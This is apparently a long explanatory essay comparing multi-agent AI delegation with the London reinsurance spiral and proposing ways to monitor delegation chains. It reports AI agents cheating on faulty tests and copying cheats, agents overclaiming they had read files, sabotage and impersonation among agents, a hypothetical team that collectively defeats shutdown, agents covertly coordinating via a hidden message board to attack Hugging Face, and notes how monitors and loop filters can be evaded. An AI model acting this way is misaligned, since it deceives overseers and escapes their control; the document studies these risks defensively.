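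Catching a cheat only partly kept other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Where they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

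Timing affected how well warnings worked. In teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

These percentages may well not hold for agents at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team had found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

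The cheating was also visible in the record, which included the code. But a manager who read only the labels would have seen the team's work passing its tests.

### Messages that agents can resist

Other forms of spread look easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. They had a language model rewrite candidate messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They then tested these messages on teams of six programming agents, and on chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings.

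Some messages persisted through ten meetings. Harmless messages, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. In the programming teams, a message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash but not among those using GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. Agents with their own tasks were less susceptible, often because they worked on those tasks and forgot to pass the message on.

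Adding a short warning about such messages to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. In a simulated social network, most attempts failed even without a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

The short warning probably worked so well here, when Vaid's agents cheated despite an explicit rule, because a message asking an agent to rewrite its own files and recruit others looks suspicious to an agent that has been told what to look for. A teammate's accepted program looks like ordinary work, and copying it helps the agent finish its task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson offers another explanation: researchers may find it hard to invent the kinds of ideas that would really emerge and spread among agents.

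Some messages, however, kept spreading after their original content had faded, which makes a long chain harder to monitor. One began by promoting American dominance and ended up as advice about the computer system the agents ran on. Searching for the original idea would have suggested that the message had died out, although agents were still passing along a later version of it.

### Groups that behave unlike their members

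Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which working as a group caused the problems. In one, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent held showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups using its other models in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

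Together, the agents in these groups had all the information they needed, and none of them lied. But they either did not mention the decisive facts or did not press them once the others had agreed, so a transcript of the discussion would show four agents reaching a consensus.

Making agents trust one another more would not be safe, because it would improve their results in the first test but worsen them in a separate one. In that test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed at around 85%.

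Agents that use the same model also tend to act alike. When Anthropic had 30 of them start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate copies of the project the same name. That did little harm, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each kept resubmitting rapidly to get its own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

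Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. The agents began to sabotage one another, and some disguised their programs as another agent's. An investigator who trusted the names in the logs could have blamed the wrong agent.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

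A made-up example shows one way this could happen. Every agent in a team shuts down when a person tells it to, but each also routinely restarts any other agent that stops responding. If someone shuts them down one at a time, the first will be running again before they reach the last. Each agent has obeyed every order, and testing any one of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

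In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to their tests. OpenAI's researchers described the attack in a talk on 5 August, and Anderson drew on that talk in an account published three weeks later.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but some communicated through a hidden message board. Those that found the board could see what others were doing, and at least one cited their behavior as a reason to continue. They also used one another's discoveries, so the group could do things a single agent might not have managed.

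OpenAI could see much less at the time because it had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. At one point it cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. The agents' written reasoning showed that they were following one another, but such reasoning only helps if somebody reads it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

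It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote. Because the monitoring was off, the case also provides little evidence about whether ordinary monitoring would have caught the group.

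A day before OpenAI's talk, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. An evaluator who runs an agent ten times normally treats the results as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the runs can influence one another, the results may be much weaker evidence, and the evaluator might not be able to tell why from the log of any single run.

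Agents sometimes report misconduct. Vaid describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group, but they had no way to stop it and it kept spreading.

### The list that did not exist

The problem was visible from the start in the AI Village, where agents spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

The Village was unusually open. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed its daily runs as an outside observer, and people noticed this mistake while it was happening.

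The Hugging Face attack went unnoticed because nobody was watching, but in this case the false belief lasted for days even though people were watching. The agents gave more weight to the name of an empty file than to what people told them. The error did little harm beyond wasting time, and this is a single anecdote about models from 2025. Still, it suggests that an error can keep spreading after someone has seen it.

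### Which findings show a hidden total?

The experiments by Xie, Vaid and Papadopoulos and their colleagues mainly show that errors, cheating and ideas can spread between agents. The researchers usually planted what spread, and in each experiment anyone who read the agents' messages or files could have followed it. Google's figure of 17.2 is not evidence that anything spread, because its agents had no contact with one another.

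The evidence that risk can accumulate unnoticed comes mostly from work on shared errors. Two models can each pass their tests and still fail on the same questions, and twenty firms can each use a respectable hiring tool and all reject the same fifth of applicants. Examining only one model or one firm would not reveal these shared failures. Barrak's chains in which other agents followed a strong planner are a smaller example, because the extra agents made the answers look better checked than they were.

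Anthropic's experiments show accumulation and concealment separately. Requests accumulated in the flooded job queue, but its operator could have measured the build-up by counting them. In the group decisions, the decisive facts stayed hidden, but no losses were accumulating. The Hugging Face attack involved some accumulation and some concealment, although OpenAI had switched off the means of seeing it.

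None of these studies measured how much a group of agents stood to lose and compared it with what their owners believed it to be. In London, that comparison became possible only after the claims had come in. None of the experiments showed the same loss returning repeatedly to agents that had already passed it on. The AI Village came closest, since the agent that invented the list was apparently among those that went looking for it.

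## Where does the comparison with reinsurance hold, and where does it fail?

No experiment has yet observed a spiral among AI agents, so the comparison with London has to rest on how people build and use agent systems. London's spiral required a path by which losses could return, companies that kept little of the risk at each step, and few outsiders to absorb the circulating losses. It grew because prices didn't reflect how the contracts fitted together and because brokers and insurance agents earned money each time a risk was passed on. Agent systems in 2026 meet some of these conditions, but seldom all at once.

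### Can a task return to an agent that passed it on?

In most agent systems, risk probably can't circle back to where it started, as it can in reinsurance. Agents are usually arranged in a tree, where one agent creates sub-agents and collects their results. Returning a result to the agent that asked for it finishes the task instead of starting another round of delegation.

Many systems are simpler still. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 case studies used fixed workflows, in which developers set the order of steps in advance. One agent always looked up a patient's insurance cover, reviewed whether treatment was necessary, and then identified risks. In the accompanying survey of 306 practitioners (a figure from *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026), 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than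 five. These are counts of steps, not hand-offs, but an agent that stops for a person this often can't take a task far on its own.

In April 2026, the blogger brcrusoe72 looked for failures in long delegation chains, found almost none, and concluded that almost nobody was running such chains. One reason may be that an agent has to explain the earlier steps each time it hands off work, so by the fourth hand-off it may write more about the history than about the task. This fits what Reid and colleagues heard from firms a few months later. Still, a lack of reported failures is weak evidence, since companies seldom publish their failures and may not notice them.

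Programming tools have become less restrictive since then. In June 2026 claudefa.st, a website about Claude Code, reported that sub-agents could now create sub-agents, although the official documentation still ruled this out. By November Anthropic allowed three layers of sub-agents by default. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the June guide to its programming agent Codex, set a default of one layer and warned that more could lead to "repeated fan-out". The September version lists no depth setting, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit for developers who build their own teams of agents on its models. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows five layers, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

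| Product | Layers of sub-agents by default | Sub-agents running at once by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 in a session |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 directly under each agent |
| OpenAI's developer feature, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree |

These limits count different things. Because OpenClaw's limit applies to each agent separately, a full tree could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents running at once. Real trees will rarely be close to full, but some agents delegate readily. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review and let them choose whether to use sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and two GLM models in 74 each, while Claude Opus 5 and the agents in Codex and Google's Gemini tool never did.

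A tree has no loops, however deep it is, but loops become possible when agents can send messages across branches. In OpenAI's developer feature, agents can give more work to any existing agent except the one at the top, so a tester could return a problem to the researcher that had passed it on. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced messages between separate Claude Code sessions, which Claude can send without the user asking. Anthropic also offers teams of agents that message one another directly, but teams are off by default, and their members can't form teams of their own.

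Developers evidently expect loops between agents. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that a receiving session limits how often each sender can write, drops identical repeats, and queues at most 50 messages, so a loop between two sessions stops by itself. Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention* teaches developers to detect loops between agents that use Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard for linking agents from different developers. Neither company reports how often loops occur.

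Agents can also form a loop without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. An agent's guess about a delivery date could come back to it this way and look like confirmation.

When one company delegates a task to another, it may have no way to rule out a loop. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe what a supplier's agent does inside its own process. A travel agency's agent could pass a request to a hotel broker's agent, which passes it to a wholesaler's agent, which then uses the travel agency's own booking service. London reinsurers had the same problem with cover they placed overseas.

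### How much does each agent keep?

An agent that delegates work can keep a share of the checking, but sometimes it keeps none. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a member can write a plan for risky work and send it to the lead agent for approval before starting. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The member's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but the approval is no evidence that the plan is good.

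Claude Code is stricter about authority. It labels each sub-agent's report so that any approval claimed there doesn't count as the user's. Requests for permission go to the person running the main session, and one team member can't approve another's request. A system can therefore delegate nearly all of the checking but very little of the power to approve.

There is little evidence on whether delegation makes agents less careful. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable often claimed to have read everything when they had not. They did this in 24 of 43 incomplete reviews where they had delegated (56%) and in 63 of 85 where they had not (74%). These figures are not evidence that delegating made the reports less honest. Delegation may not have caused the difference, though, because the agents chose when to delegate and did so more on some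 tasks than on others.

### Are there enough outsiders?

For agents, the equivalent of an outside reinsurer is anything outside the group that can stop a bad item, such as a person who reads it, a test that fails, or a bank that refuses a payment.

Most current systems have such outsiders. About three-quarters of the production agents in the 2025 survey depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. But these people may catch fewer errors than that figure suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors, so someone who reads only the final answer is a weak safeguard.

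A second agent that reviews the first agent's work may run on the same model. All the agents in a tree built with OpenAI's developer feature share one model, and a nested sub-agent in Claude Code normally runs on the same model as the agent that created it. Since similar models often make the same mistakes, such a reviewer is more like another London syndicate than an outside reinsurer.

### What does it cost to pass a task on?

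London's underwriters mispriced risk, but agents do not normally charge one another for it at all. The cost of delegating a task depends mainly on how much text the models process, not on what could go wrong, so an instruction to delete a customer database can be cheaper to carry out than one to summarise it.

Agents rely on permissions where reinsurers relied on prices, and permissions can fail to reflect the structure of a chain just as badly as prices did. Under the A2A standard, an agent can pause and request authorisation, and the request passes up the chain to someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the standard deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone can revoke it. A manager may mean to approve one purchase, while an agent five hand-offs away treats the answer as approval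 for every similar purchase.

The rewards for passing work on are much weaker than in the London reinsurance market. No agent earns a broker's 10% commission, and the user pays for the extra text that sub-agents process. Companies that charge by the amount of text their models process earn more when customers' agents delegate more. But OpenAI recommends its default of three active sub-agents for most work, and Anthropic advises starting with three to five team members, so neither is pushing customers towards the largest possible teams. People delegate mainly because it saves time or improves the result.

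### Losses that do not have to add up

London's reinsurers could pass a claim around many times, but the amounts they were each left to cover still added up to the original loss. Losses caused by agents don't have to add up this way. If three agents each receive the same request to refund a customer £100 and all three pay, the company pays £300 instead of £100. If one agent deletes 500 files and another restores them from a backup, the company loses almost nothing. Counting hand-offs would not distinguish these cases.

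Agents can also make a problem multiply in a way that reinsurers could not. A reinsurer could claim back no more than it had paid out, so the amount in circulation could not grow from one round to the next. An agent can send the same bad instruction to several others. Suppose each agent passes it to n others, and each recipient has a probability c of stopping it. The number of copies in circulation then changes each round by a factor of

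n × (1 − c)

If each agent delegates to one other (n = 1) and stops 10% of the bad instructions it receives (c = 10%), the copies die away at the same rate as claims with 10% leakage. If each agent delegates to three others and stops half of what it receives, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so one bad instruction becomes about 58 after ten rounds. With three delegates per agent, the copies die away only if agents stop more than two-thirds of them. A level of checking that would have ended the London spiral quickly may be far too low for agents that delegate widely.

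Every London contract also had a limit, so a loss stopped circulating when the cover ran out, even if nobody kept any of it. An instruction such as "buy any data you need" has no limit. The settings in the table above cap the number of agents, but one agent with an unlimited budget could still do more damage than twenty with small budgets.

Speed makes agents both easier and harder to manage than reinsurance. London's underwriters kept selling cover for years while old claims were still passing between them. A group of agents could complete as many rounds in an afternoon, so its owner could discover the damage before taking on years of further business. But people may be too slow to intervene while the damage is happening.

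The clearest advantage agent systems have over the London market is better records. Software can log every hand-off, and an agent in OpenAI's developer feature can list every agent in the tree, with its status and latest task. Equitas had to build its records years afterwards. Within one company, failing to find the total risk is therefore closer to the avoidable part of London's ignorance, where underwriters could have done the sums but didn't. Users and agents can still normally see only part of the chain, though. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from the agents directly beneath it, and the user receives only the main agent's report.

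### The mortgage securities of 2007–08

Kay argues that the structured credit markets of the 2000s closely repeated events at Lloyd's. Banks pooled mortgages and sold investors the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. Repayments went to the senior tranche first and the lowest tranche last, so the lowest tranche bore the first losses. Other firms then pooled the hard-to-sell middle tranches and sliced them again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), sometimes repeating the process several times.

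The actuary Fackler (2023), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, finds the same pooling, layering and cycles in the reinsurance and CDO markets, but finds that reinsurers have much stronger reasons to be careful. A reinsurer normally keeps part of the risk, so it loses money if it has chosen its risks badly. It also has to pay its customer even if its own reinsurer fails, which gives it a reason to choose a strong one. The seller of a CDO received its money at the start, so it had no reason to care whether the buyer could bear a loss. When demand was high, the seller could pass on every tranche within days, so it also had little reason to examine the mortgages.

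Fackler writes that reinsurers distrust any company unwilling to keep even a small part of its own business, and that reinsurance chains rarely have more than four or five links. The London spiral was an exception on both counts. Its syndicates would bear the loss if their reinsurers failed, but such an incentive to be careful evidently does little good if people can't see the risk or don't look for it.

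After the crisis, Europe and the United States required sellers of such securities to keep at least 5% of the risk. This may make sellers more careful, but it would do little to stop a loss from circulating. Under Stanard and Wacek's formula, if companies keep 5% at each round and there is no other leakage, their claims on one another can still add up to twenty times the first claim.

By contrast, making each agent check part of the work would slow the spread of an error but would not give the agent anything to lose. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is temporary, so threats of dismissal or liability do not deter it. Only the companies and people behind the agents can have a financial reason to be careful.

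The mortgage market is a better model than reinsurance when an agent relies on someone else's verdict and has no further stake once it has passed the work on. Fackler reports that brokers sometimes gave investors no more than ten minutes to accept a deal, so the investors had to trust the rating. An agent that receives an attestation from a delegate's delegate is in much the same position.

It also explains shared errors better. In one of Fackler's examples, a hundred reinsurance contracts each pay up to €4 million, and a further contract covers their combined losses above €200 million. If the losses are independent, the further contract pays only if more than fifty of the hundred have losses in the same year, so its fair price is close to nothing. If the losses all rise and fall together, its fair price is about a third of the premiums on the hundred contracts. Examined one at a time, the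 contracts look the same in both cases, like the three agents that share an exchange-rate tool.

Schwartzman observes in *The Game of ‘Pass the Risk’* that the London losses stayed largely within British reinsurance and emerged slowly enough for Lloyd's to respond, while the mortgage losses quickly spread to banks and businesses around the world. Agents that work in seconds and share a few model suppliers are closer to the mortgage market in both speed and reach.

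### Software supply chains

Neither financial market is a good model for a flaw that gets copied. Most programs include components written by other people, and those components include others. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs use to keep records of their activity. The flaw exposed companies around the world at once, and many did not know they used Log4j because it was part of somebody else's product.

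Each company had its own copy of the same flaw, which did not need to circulate among them, and no company had passed a loss to another. Many agent failures would probably look like this. Reid and colleagues note that when a company runs many agents from one specification, a flaw in the specification appears identically in all of them, which doesn't happen with employees who think independently. The remedy is also closer to a software fix than to anything in reinsurance, since the owner can correct the specification once and replace every copy.

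Software components are easier to trace than agents. A given version of a component has fixed code, and developers can usually list what it depends on before they run it. An agent may choose its delegates while working and write them new instructions each time. A list of components would show that two agents use the same model, but not that one had told the other to skip a check.

### Which agent systems could produce a spiral?

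A full spiral requires that something keep returning to agents that have already passed it on, and that those agents add cost or apparent assurance while barely checking it. The systems in use differ mainly in whether anything can return in this way.

| Kind of system | Can a task or claim return? | What could build up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Not unless the developer adds a loop | Errors from a shared model or tool |
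| Tree whose sub-agents only report upwards | No | Spending and copied errors across many branches |
| Agents that message one another freely | Yes | Repeated work and empty approvals |
| Agents that share files or memory | Yes | Claims that seem to have independent support |
| Chain across several companies | Possibly, without anyone knowing | Any of these |

The first two rows cover most of what companies were running in 2025 and 2026. The danger in those cases is accumulation. It can be severe, as it was with Log4j, but the owner can in principle work out the total risk by listing the agents, their limits and what they share.

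In the other rows, tasks, claims and approvals could circulate, but money could not circulate as it did in London. That would require the agents' owners to guarantee one another's losses, and none of the products described here includes such an arrangement. The nearest equivalent is an approval that several agents repeat although none of them has done the checking to justify it.

Anthropic's protections should stop a rapid loop of messages but may not stop a slow one. Language models rarely phrase something the same way twice, so a filter for identical repeats could miss a reworded claim, and a rate limit would not catch a claim that returns once a day. Shared files are even harder to protect this way, because the agents send each other no messages for a rate limit to count.

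## What monitoring would show the total risk in a delegation chain?

A rate limit cannot detect a claim that returns through a shared file. Detecting it requires a record of where the claim came from. The three worked cases also require records: the $1,000 spending limit that multiplied to $31,000, the exchange-rate tool that three agents shared, and the approvals that agents gave without checking. No single record would reveal all three problems, and most of these records are harder to keep once a task leaves the company.

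| Record | Who can keep it | Multiplied spending limit | Shared tool | Approvals without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier on every step | The company running the agents | Shows what the agents spent | Only if someone compares separate jobs | Shows whether an agent looked anything up |
| Signed grants of authority | Whoever grants the authority | Yes, before any spending | No | No |
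| Hand-offs on a fixed form | Delegator and delegate | Only with a box for the whole job's budget | Only with a box for tools used | Yes, if agents fill it in truthfully |
| Check of the result against the request | Whoever made the request | Only after the spending | Only with a second source of rates | Yes, from a sample |
| List of shared models, tools and suppliers | Each company, for its own agents | No | Yes, inside the company | Shows which approvals came from the same model |

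### Following a request from step to step

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow requests through websites where dozens of programs work together. The first program gives the request an identifier. Every later program records that identifier in its own log, along with which step called it, so software can reconstruct the steps as a tree. The same method works for agents as long as every hand-off carries the identifier.

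OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for such logs, began adapting them to language models in April 2024, according to the software company Greptime (2026). The monitoring company Honeycomb uses one identifier from this format to group all the records of an agent session. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August. Until there is an official release, two companies may well log the same hand-off differently.

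In the spending example, a trace would put all 31 agents in one tree, where 25 purchases of the same $900 dataset would be hard to miss. But a trace records what agents did, so it would show the $31,000 they could have spent only if each agent also logged its limit. The company publication TinyFish points out that the draft format identifies which software ran, but not who authorised it, what constraints it ran under, or whether they held.

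Tracing is more useful for the approvals. If an agent approved a supplier's bank details without calling any tool to look them up, it can't have compared them with an outside source. But a lookup doesn't prove that the agent made the comparison, since it could have ignored the result.

The trace ends wherever someone stops copying the identifier. Amex GBT's agents could continue the employer's trace, but the employer would see their steps only if Amex GBT sent them back. Shared files also break the trace inside a company. If one agent guesses a delivery date and enters it in a spreadsheet without the identifier, the trace won't link that agent to another that later reads the date.

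### Who authorised whom

To fill the gap that TinyFish describes, Tomašev and colleagues want every agent and person in a chain to sign their messages with an identifier, and they want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. Zhu and colleagues describe how this could work between companies that share no login system. Each agent would carry signed credentials, and the companies would record grants of authority in a common ledger that none of them could secretly alter. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

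If every grant of authority named the grant it came from, the record for the spending example would contain 31 grants of $1,000, all descending from a single permission to spend $1,000. Anyone who added them up would see before the first purchase that they exceeded the original permission. The record would also show that an expenses agent requested a payment without authority, because nobody entitled to approve payments would appear above the request. Signatures would also have made it harder for the agents in Anthropic's experiment to pass off their programs as another agent's.

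They would not help with mistakes that agents make under genuine authority. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a ledger cannot show whether an agent's reasoning is correct or the information it retrieved is true. The manager who could work out a colleague's salary from two permitted sources would have a valid grant for each.

### Hand-offs on a form

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the delegator write down each delegate's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report and what proof of competence it needs. They also recommend that the delegator keep dividing a task until someone can verify each piece, for instance with an automated test. A request to "improve the website" is too vague to verify, so the delegator would need to divide it into specific requests, such as making every page load within two seconds.

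For approvals, the form could replace "approved" with fields for whether the agent checked the item, against what source, and when. The 729 faulty items that reached the fourth agent with three approvals would then arrive with three "not checked" entries, so the fourth agent would have no reason to think anyone had checked them.

Agents may fill in the form incorrectly. Some Claude models often claimed to have read every file in a review when they hadn't. But specific claims are easier to test than vague ones. If an agent lists the bank's register as its source, the trace should contain a call to the register.

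### Comparing the result with the request

Someone who still has the original request can check the result against it, whatever happened in between. That check would have caught the ticket from the wrong airport and the 400 closed complaints.

Rechecking a random sample of approved records can expose approvals given without a real check. Suppose 10,000 supplier records, 1,000 of them faulty, pass through a chain of three agents. The agents catch 271 of the faulty records, and all three approve the other 9,729, of which 729 are wrong. A person who rechecks 100 of the approved records at random should find seven or eight faulty ones. If all three agents had really checked every record, there would be none.

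The other two cases are harder. A bill for 25 copies of a dataset would look wrong to whoever asked for one report, but by then the money has been spent. A faulty exchange rate will go unnoticed unless the checker gets the rate from another source.

When the person who made the request can't judge the result, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof, or a vote among several agents that rewards those in the majority. They think such votes may make checking by language models more robust, but that depends on the voters making different mistakes. The models tested on Colombian law usually made the same mistakes, and a vote that rewards agreement could end up rewarding mistakes like these.

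### Listing what the agents share

Traces from separate jobs have separate identifiers, so a fault in a tool shared by three jobs shows up as three unrelated errors. To connect them, a company needs a list of every model, tool and supplier its agents rely on. It can build part of this list automatically. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends including the name of the requested model in the label of each logged call, so a search of the logs will show which agents use which model.

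The list becomes a measure of risk when someone adds up the possible losses. The entry for the exchange-rate tool would show three agents that could each lose $100,000, or $300,000 in total, if the tool fails. Lloyd's similarly asks its syndicates to estimate their possible losses from windstorms.

Such a list will usually understate what the agents have in common, because a supplier may not disclose which model it uses, and different models can make the same mistakes. No list can show how often the agents fail together, but a company with a lot at stake could measure this by running its agents on the same test cases. To find a model that several companies share, someone would need all their lists.

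### When A relies on B to watch C

In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, B sends A an attestation, which is a signed report on C's work. A then monitors B's ability to monitor C, rather than monitoring C directly. When B delivers, A checks the work B did itself and checks that B properly verified C's. In a longer chain, every delegator does the same for the level below it.

This has real advantages. B cannot later deny having signed the report, and nobody has to watch more than their own delegates.

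But London's underwriters worked in nearly the same way. Each asked the next company in line for figures, which depended on what others had told that company. Even honest answers could be useless, because premium income was easy to report but had little to do with how much a disaster would cost. A quality score of 0.87 could easily be just as unhelpful for AI agents, since A can't tell from it what C could break.

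Errors also accumulate as a report passes through more agents, though the report looks the same however many it has passed through. If each agent judges the report beneath it correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes pass upwards uncorrected, a report that has come through five agents is right about 77% of the time.

Attestations can completely hide a shared dependency. Suppose a bank wants two separate opinions on a borrower and hires two firms, B and E. Both pass the work to C, and neither tells the bank. The bank receives two signed reports with good scores, but both describe the same piece of work. London reinsurers had a similar experience with cover they placed overseas.

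Whether the proposal would prevent this depends on how much B has to disclose. Tomašev and colleagues describe a task ending with B submitting the full chain of attestations, including one signed by C, so the bank would see C's signature twice. But they also accept that B may not want a client to know its supplier. A summary signed only by B would protect this trade secret, but it would also hide C's involvement, which the bank needs to know about.

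They suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. The certifier could add a hundred faulty pieces of work to what C sends and count how many B catches, which would help interpret the score of 0.87. It could also hold B's and E's supplier lists in confidence and warn the bank that the lists overlap, without naming C. That warning may be more useful than the test, since B cannot know what E does.

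However, a certificate goes out of date when B changes its model, and certifiers can miss the same risks as others in their field at the time. The advisers who examined Victory for NRG mostly met the standards of their professions, but Victory's losses far exceeded its reserves.

### Would a complete record be enough?

Reinsurance is a good test of what someone could work out if they assembled all these records, because reinsurance contracts state exactly what each company has to pay.

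Klages-Mundt and Minca (2019), in *Cascading Losses in Reinsurance Networks*, treat each contract as a rule with three numbers: the retention d, the limit c, and the share γ of the loss above the retention that the reinsurer pays. If s is the buyer's direct loss and y is the total of other companies' claims on the buyer, then

claim = min(c, γ × (s + y − d))

or zero if the loss is below the retention. The claims in y may themselves depend on this one, so the rules have to hold for all the contracts at once. Mathematicians call a set of claims that satisfies them all a fixed point.

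One way to find the final claims is to start with none, apply every rule, and repeat with the new claims until nothing changes. This follows the path of real claims and can take arbitrarily long. With ample cover and 10% leakage, the circulating claims take 44 rounds to shrink to 1% of their initial size. With 1% leakage they take about 460 rounds, and with 0.1% about 4,600.

Klages-Mundt and Minca's faster method starts with a guess about which contracts are paying and which have reached their limits. The rules then become linear equations, which a computer can solve in one go, however many times the loss would have circulated. If the solution contradicts the guess, the computer corrects the guess and solves again. For m contracts, the running time grows no faster than m⁴, so doubling the number of contracts multiplies the upper bound by 16.

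That guarantee holds only if losses shrink as they circulate, for every combination of contracts that could be paying at once. Losses shrink if the spectral radius, which measures feedback in Xie and colleagues' model of spreading errors, is below 1. A ring of companies that each pass on all their losses doesn't meet this condition.

Such a ring can also have more than one fixed point, or set of claims that is consistent. If B and C reinsure each other with no retention, and each claims $10 million from the other, their books agree whether or not there was ever a disaster. Klages-Mundt and Minca treat this as an opportunity for fraud. Agents could also produce such claims by accident, as they nearly did with the contact list in the AI Village. Checking that the records agree would expose neither the fraud nor the accident, so someone has to trace the claim back to something outside the loop.

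### Why the type of contract matters

Klages-Mundt and Minca criticise an earlier model, which assumed that all reinsurance was proportional and that reinsurers bought no reinsurance themselves. The second assumption meant that a loss could travel only two steps, so a spiral was impossible. Even without it, treating all contracts as proportional makes a network look safer than it is.

Suppose three companies insure each other in a ring, where A buys cover from B, B from C, and C from A. A loss of $7 million hits A. If each contract passes on half of every claim, $1 million comes back to A, so A receives $8 million of claims in total. A keeps $4 million of the loss, B keeps $2 million, and C keeps $1 million. If the contracts pass on 51% instead, each company's loss changes by less than $50,000.

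Now suppose the three companies have excess of loss contracts with no retention. A's cover has a limit of $100 million, and the other two have limits of $110 million each. The loss passes around the three companies until A's cover runs out, and A bears all $7 million. If A had bought the $110 million cover and B the $100 million, B would have borne the whole loss. Each company's cover is at least fourteen times the loss, but none of them could tell from its own contracts who would pay.

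Klages-Mundt and Minca found similar sensitivity in a simulated network of 2,609 American insurers and reinsurers. They built it from 2012 regulatory filings, which give premiums but not full contract terms, so they estimated the terms from industry rules of thumb. After a disaster expected once in 250 years, changing the network's numbers by 2.5% could move a firm's return on its capital by 100 percentage points and changed whether eight firms failed. They also ran 100 disasters through comparable networks of each type. The excess of loss network consistently had more failures and left more of the original insurance claims unpaid. This comparison held premiums and capital fixed, though real companies would adjust them.

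Rules for agents often have thresholds too. An agent that must ask a person before paying more than $10,000 can pay twelve invoices of $9,900 without asking, for a total of $118,800. Someone who assumes people review a steady share of all spending would miss this.

Total risk is also harder to calculate for agents than for reinsurers, because no contract fixes which delegate an agent will choose or what it will write to that delegate. This hardly matters when the agents form a tree, since adding up their limits gives the maximum total risk. When they form a loop, the same sum is still an upper bound, but it may be far too high.

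### Networks that defeat calculation

Regulators running a stress test need to work out what share of its debts each bank could pay after a shock. In some financial networks, this is hard to calculate even when every contract is known and fixed. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) studies this problem. If the banks have only lent to one another, a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

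Credit default swaps change this because they pay their holder if some third company fails, so what one bank owes can depend on whether another fails. If failures carry extra costs, there may be no consistent set of payments, and deciding whether there is one is NP-complete. A fast method for deciding this could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Without those costs, a solution always exists, but finding even a close approximation is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem. The difficulty comes from "naked" swaps, whose holders have not lent to the company the swap covers. If nobody holds these, a simple repeated calculation works well.

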